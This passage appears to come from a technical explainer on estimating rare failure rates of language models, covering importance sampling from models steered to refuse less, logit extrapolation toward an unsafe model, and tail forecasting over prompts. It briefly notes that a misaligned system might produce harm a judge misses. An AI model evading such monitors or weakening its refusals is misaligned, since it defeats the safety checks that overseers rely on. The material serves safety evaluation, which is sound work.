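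The rule requires independent draws, and repeated replies to the same prompt are not independent when estimating the average rate over prompts. A tester who draws 1,000 replies to each of 3,000 prompts has three million outputs but only 3,000 independent prompts. If all the replies are safe, one prompt in 1,000 could still be dangerous, so the bound on the average rate is about one in 1,000. In the opening example, such a test would have a 74% chance of missing every bad prompt, and more replies per prompt wouldn't help. One reply to each of three million prompts would support the bound of one in a million but would show little about any single prompt.

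Estimating a rate takes more data than bounding it. Ten failures in 10,000 outputs give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million direct samples.

### How a poor proposal misleads importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce this number. Let y₁ to y_k be outputs drawn from the proposal distribution r, and write 1_U(y) for a function that is 1 if y is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the model's unsafe rate is

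ε̂ = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1_U(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/r(yᵢ)

Its average is exactly ε if r can produce every unsafe output that p can. Its variance is

(1/k) · (Σ p(y)²/r(y) − ε²)

where the sum runs over the unsafe outputs. The best proposal is p restricted to the unsafe outputs and renormalised. Every draw then has a weight of ε, and the variance is zero. But sampling from that proposal directly is as hard as the original problem.

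The variance is large when the proposal r almost never produces some of the unsafe outputs. Suppose that p produces insults and threats, each with probability one in two million, so ε is one in a million. The proposal produces insults half the time but threats only once in 100,000 draws. In 99% of runs with 1,000 draws, no threat appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. Nothing looks wrong in these runs, because all the insults have the same small weight. In the other 1%, at least one threat appears, with 50,000 times the weight of an insult, and the estimate is at least about 50 times the true rate. A proposal that produced insults and threats a quarter of the time each would have a typical error of 3% over 1,000 draws.

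Longer outputs make the problem worse, because an output's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. Suppose the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a 400-token output, the logarithm of the output's weight has a standard deviation of 2, and the variance of the output's weight is about 54 times the square of its average. For a 1,600-token output, the variance is about nine million times the square of the average.

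### Sampling from a deliberately less safe model

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by steering the tested model to weaken its tendency to refuse. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but also moves the proposal further from the original model, so they limit the mismatch in two ways. At each token, they can mix in some of the original model's probabilities, which sets a minimum for the proposal's density ratio. They can also switch to the original model after a chosen number of tokens, so that every later token has a weight of exactly one.

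They choose the steering strength, mixing share and switching point together, using a tenth of the requests, to bring the proposal as close as possible to the ideal one in KL divergence. They then use the same settings for all the requests. In their tests, the chosen proposal had a smaller error than alternatives with other steering strengths, for every model.

For most requests, the estimate from 1,000 proposal samples closely matched the estimate from 10,000 direct samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in tests on two of the models, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

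These checks are weak for failure rates below about one in 10,000, because 10,000 direct samples would then contain few or no failures. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful reply. Some published estimates are far below one in 10,000, including one of five in a trillion, and no direct test has come close to confirming them. An estimate that low could be wrong by a huge factor if the tested model has a kind of failure that the steered model seldom produces.

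Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires access to the model's weights and that a capable misaligned system might produce harm the judge doesn't recognise. They tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

### Extrapolating between two models

A method from May 2026, logit path extrapolation, uses a less safe model without computing any importance weights. It blends the scores, or logits, that two models give each token i:

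zᵢ(s) = s · zᵢ(original) + (1 − s) · zᵢ(less safe)

The blend is the less safe model at s = 0 and the original model at s = 1. A tester measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of s where compliance is common, then extrapolates to s = 1. If the rate is 10% at s = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending a straight line through the logarithms of these rates gives a predicted rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

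If each reply were a single choice between two tokens, comply and refuse, the log-odds of complying would be exactly linear in s. A real reply involves many choices, so the linear relationship is only an empirical pattern. In the tests, the relationship was roughly linear when the compliance rate was below 50%.

The tests used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it modified to remove its tendency to refuse. For each of 200 harmful prompts, the researchers had 100,000 replies from the original model. They took the prompts with no compliant reply in 100 tries and tested how well each method separated those with at least one compliant reply in 100,000 from those with none. Extrapolation did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling.

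The thirtyfold saving applies to ranking prompts, not to estimating their rates accurately. A method could rank the prompts correctly even if every estimated rate were ten times too high. The division into two groups is also noisy, since a prompt with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no compliant replies among 100,000. The importance sampling in the comparison used the unsafe model without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to reduce the variance.

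The procedure may also overestimate low rates. It moves from the unsafe model towards the original in steps of 0.05, with at most 100 replies per step, and stops at the first step with no compliant reply. With 100 replies, any step with a compliant reply has a measured rate of at least 1%, even if its true rate is lower. This makes the fitted line too flat near its end. When fewer than two steps have a compliant reply, which happened for fewer than one prompt in 100, the procedure assigns a rate of one in a million.

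It can also underestimate the rate if the two models fail differently. Suppose the unsafe model often insults users in one way. The original model insults users that way once in a million replies, but in another way once in 100,000. As s approaches 1, the first kind of insult dominates the measurements, so the line gives an estimate of one in a million and misses most of the risk.

### Estimating rates over many prompts

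Wu and Hilton's study was a forerunner of both methods, but it treated the prompt as random instead of the reply. They took three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that always output the likeliest token, and estimated how often a random input would produce a particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates and selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each method they tested to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

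Importance sampling gave the best estimates. It works by searching for inputs that make the target token more likely, much as learned proposals are used in training to search for bad outputs. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the networks' internal activations. One version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them across samples, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than direct sampling. They are still interested in it because importance sampling is likely to fail when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour.

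*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rates over prompts without access to the model's weights. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that provoke the most extreme replies and generates variations whose replies are at least as extreme. Repeating this expresses one small probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of five stages and a fifth of the last group reach the target, the estimated rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or two in a million.

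They applied the method to extremely long replies on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to extreme repetition on the ten open ones. They report estimates from as few as 200 replies, but a sample that small must leave a large error. With 40 independent prompts at each of five stages, the typical error would be about as large as the estimate. The method also needs a graded measure such as length, because a yes-or-no safety test has no intermediate stages.

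Eshra and colleagues generated prompts from another model's token representations, and the estimated rates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. They describe the results as controlled comparisons between models, not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

A developer may care more about the worst prompt that users will send than about the average. If F(t) is the share of prompts with an unsafe rate of at most t, the probability that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds t is

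1 − F(t)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst rates among the rest. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. A kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 prompts would also have a 79% chance of being absent from an evaluation set the size of the first group, about 2,300 prompts.

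Jones and colleagues address the second problem by extrapolating the tail of F beyond the prompts they tested. This works only if the test prompts resemble those that users will send, so they suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or small trial releases. They also propose tracking the highest rate among the prompts received so far and updating the forecast while the model is in use.
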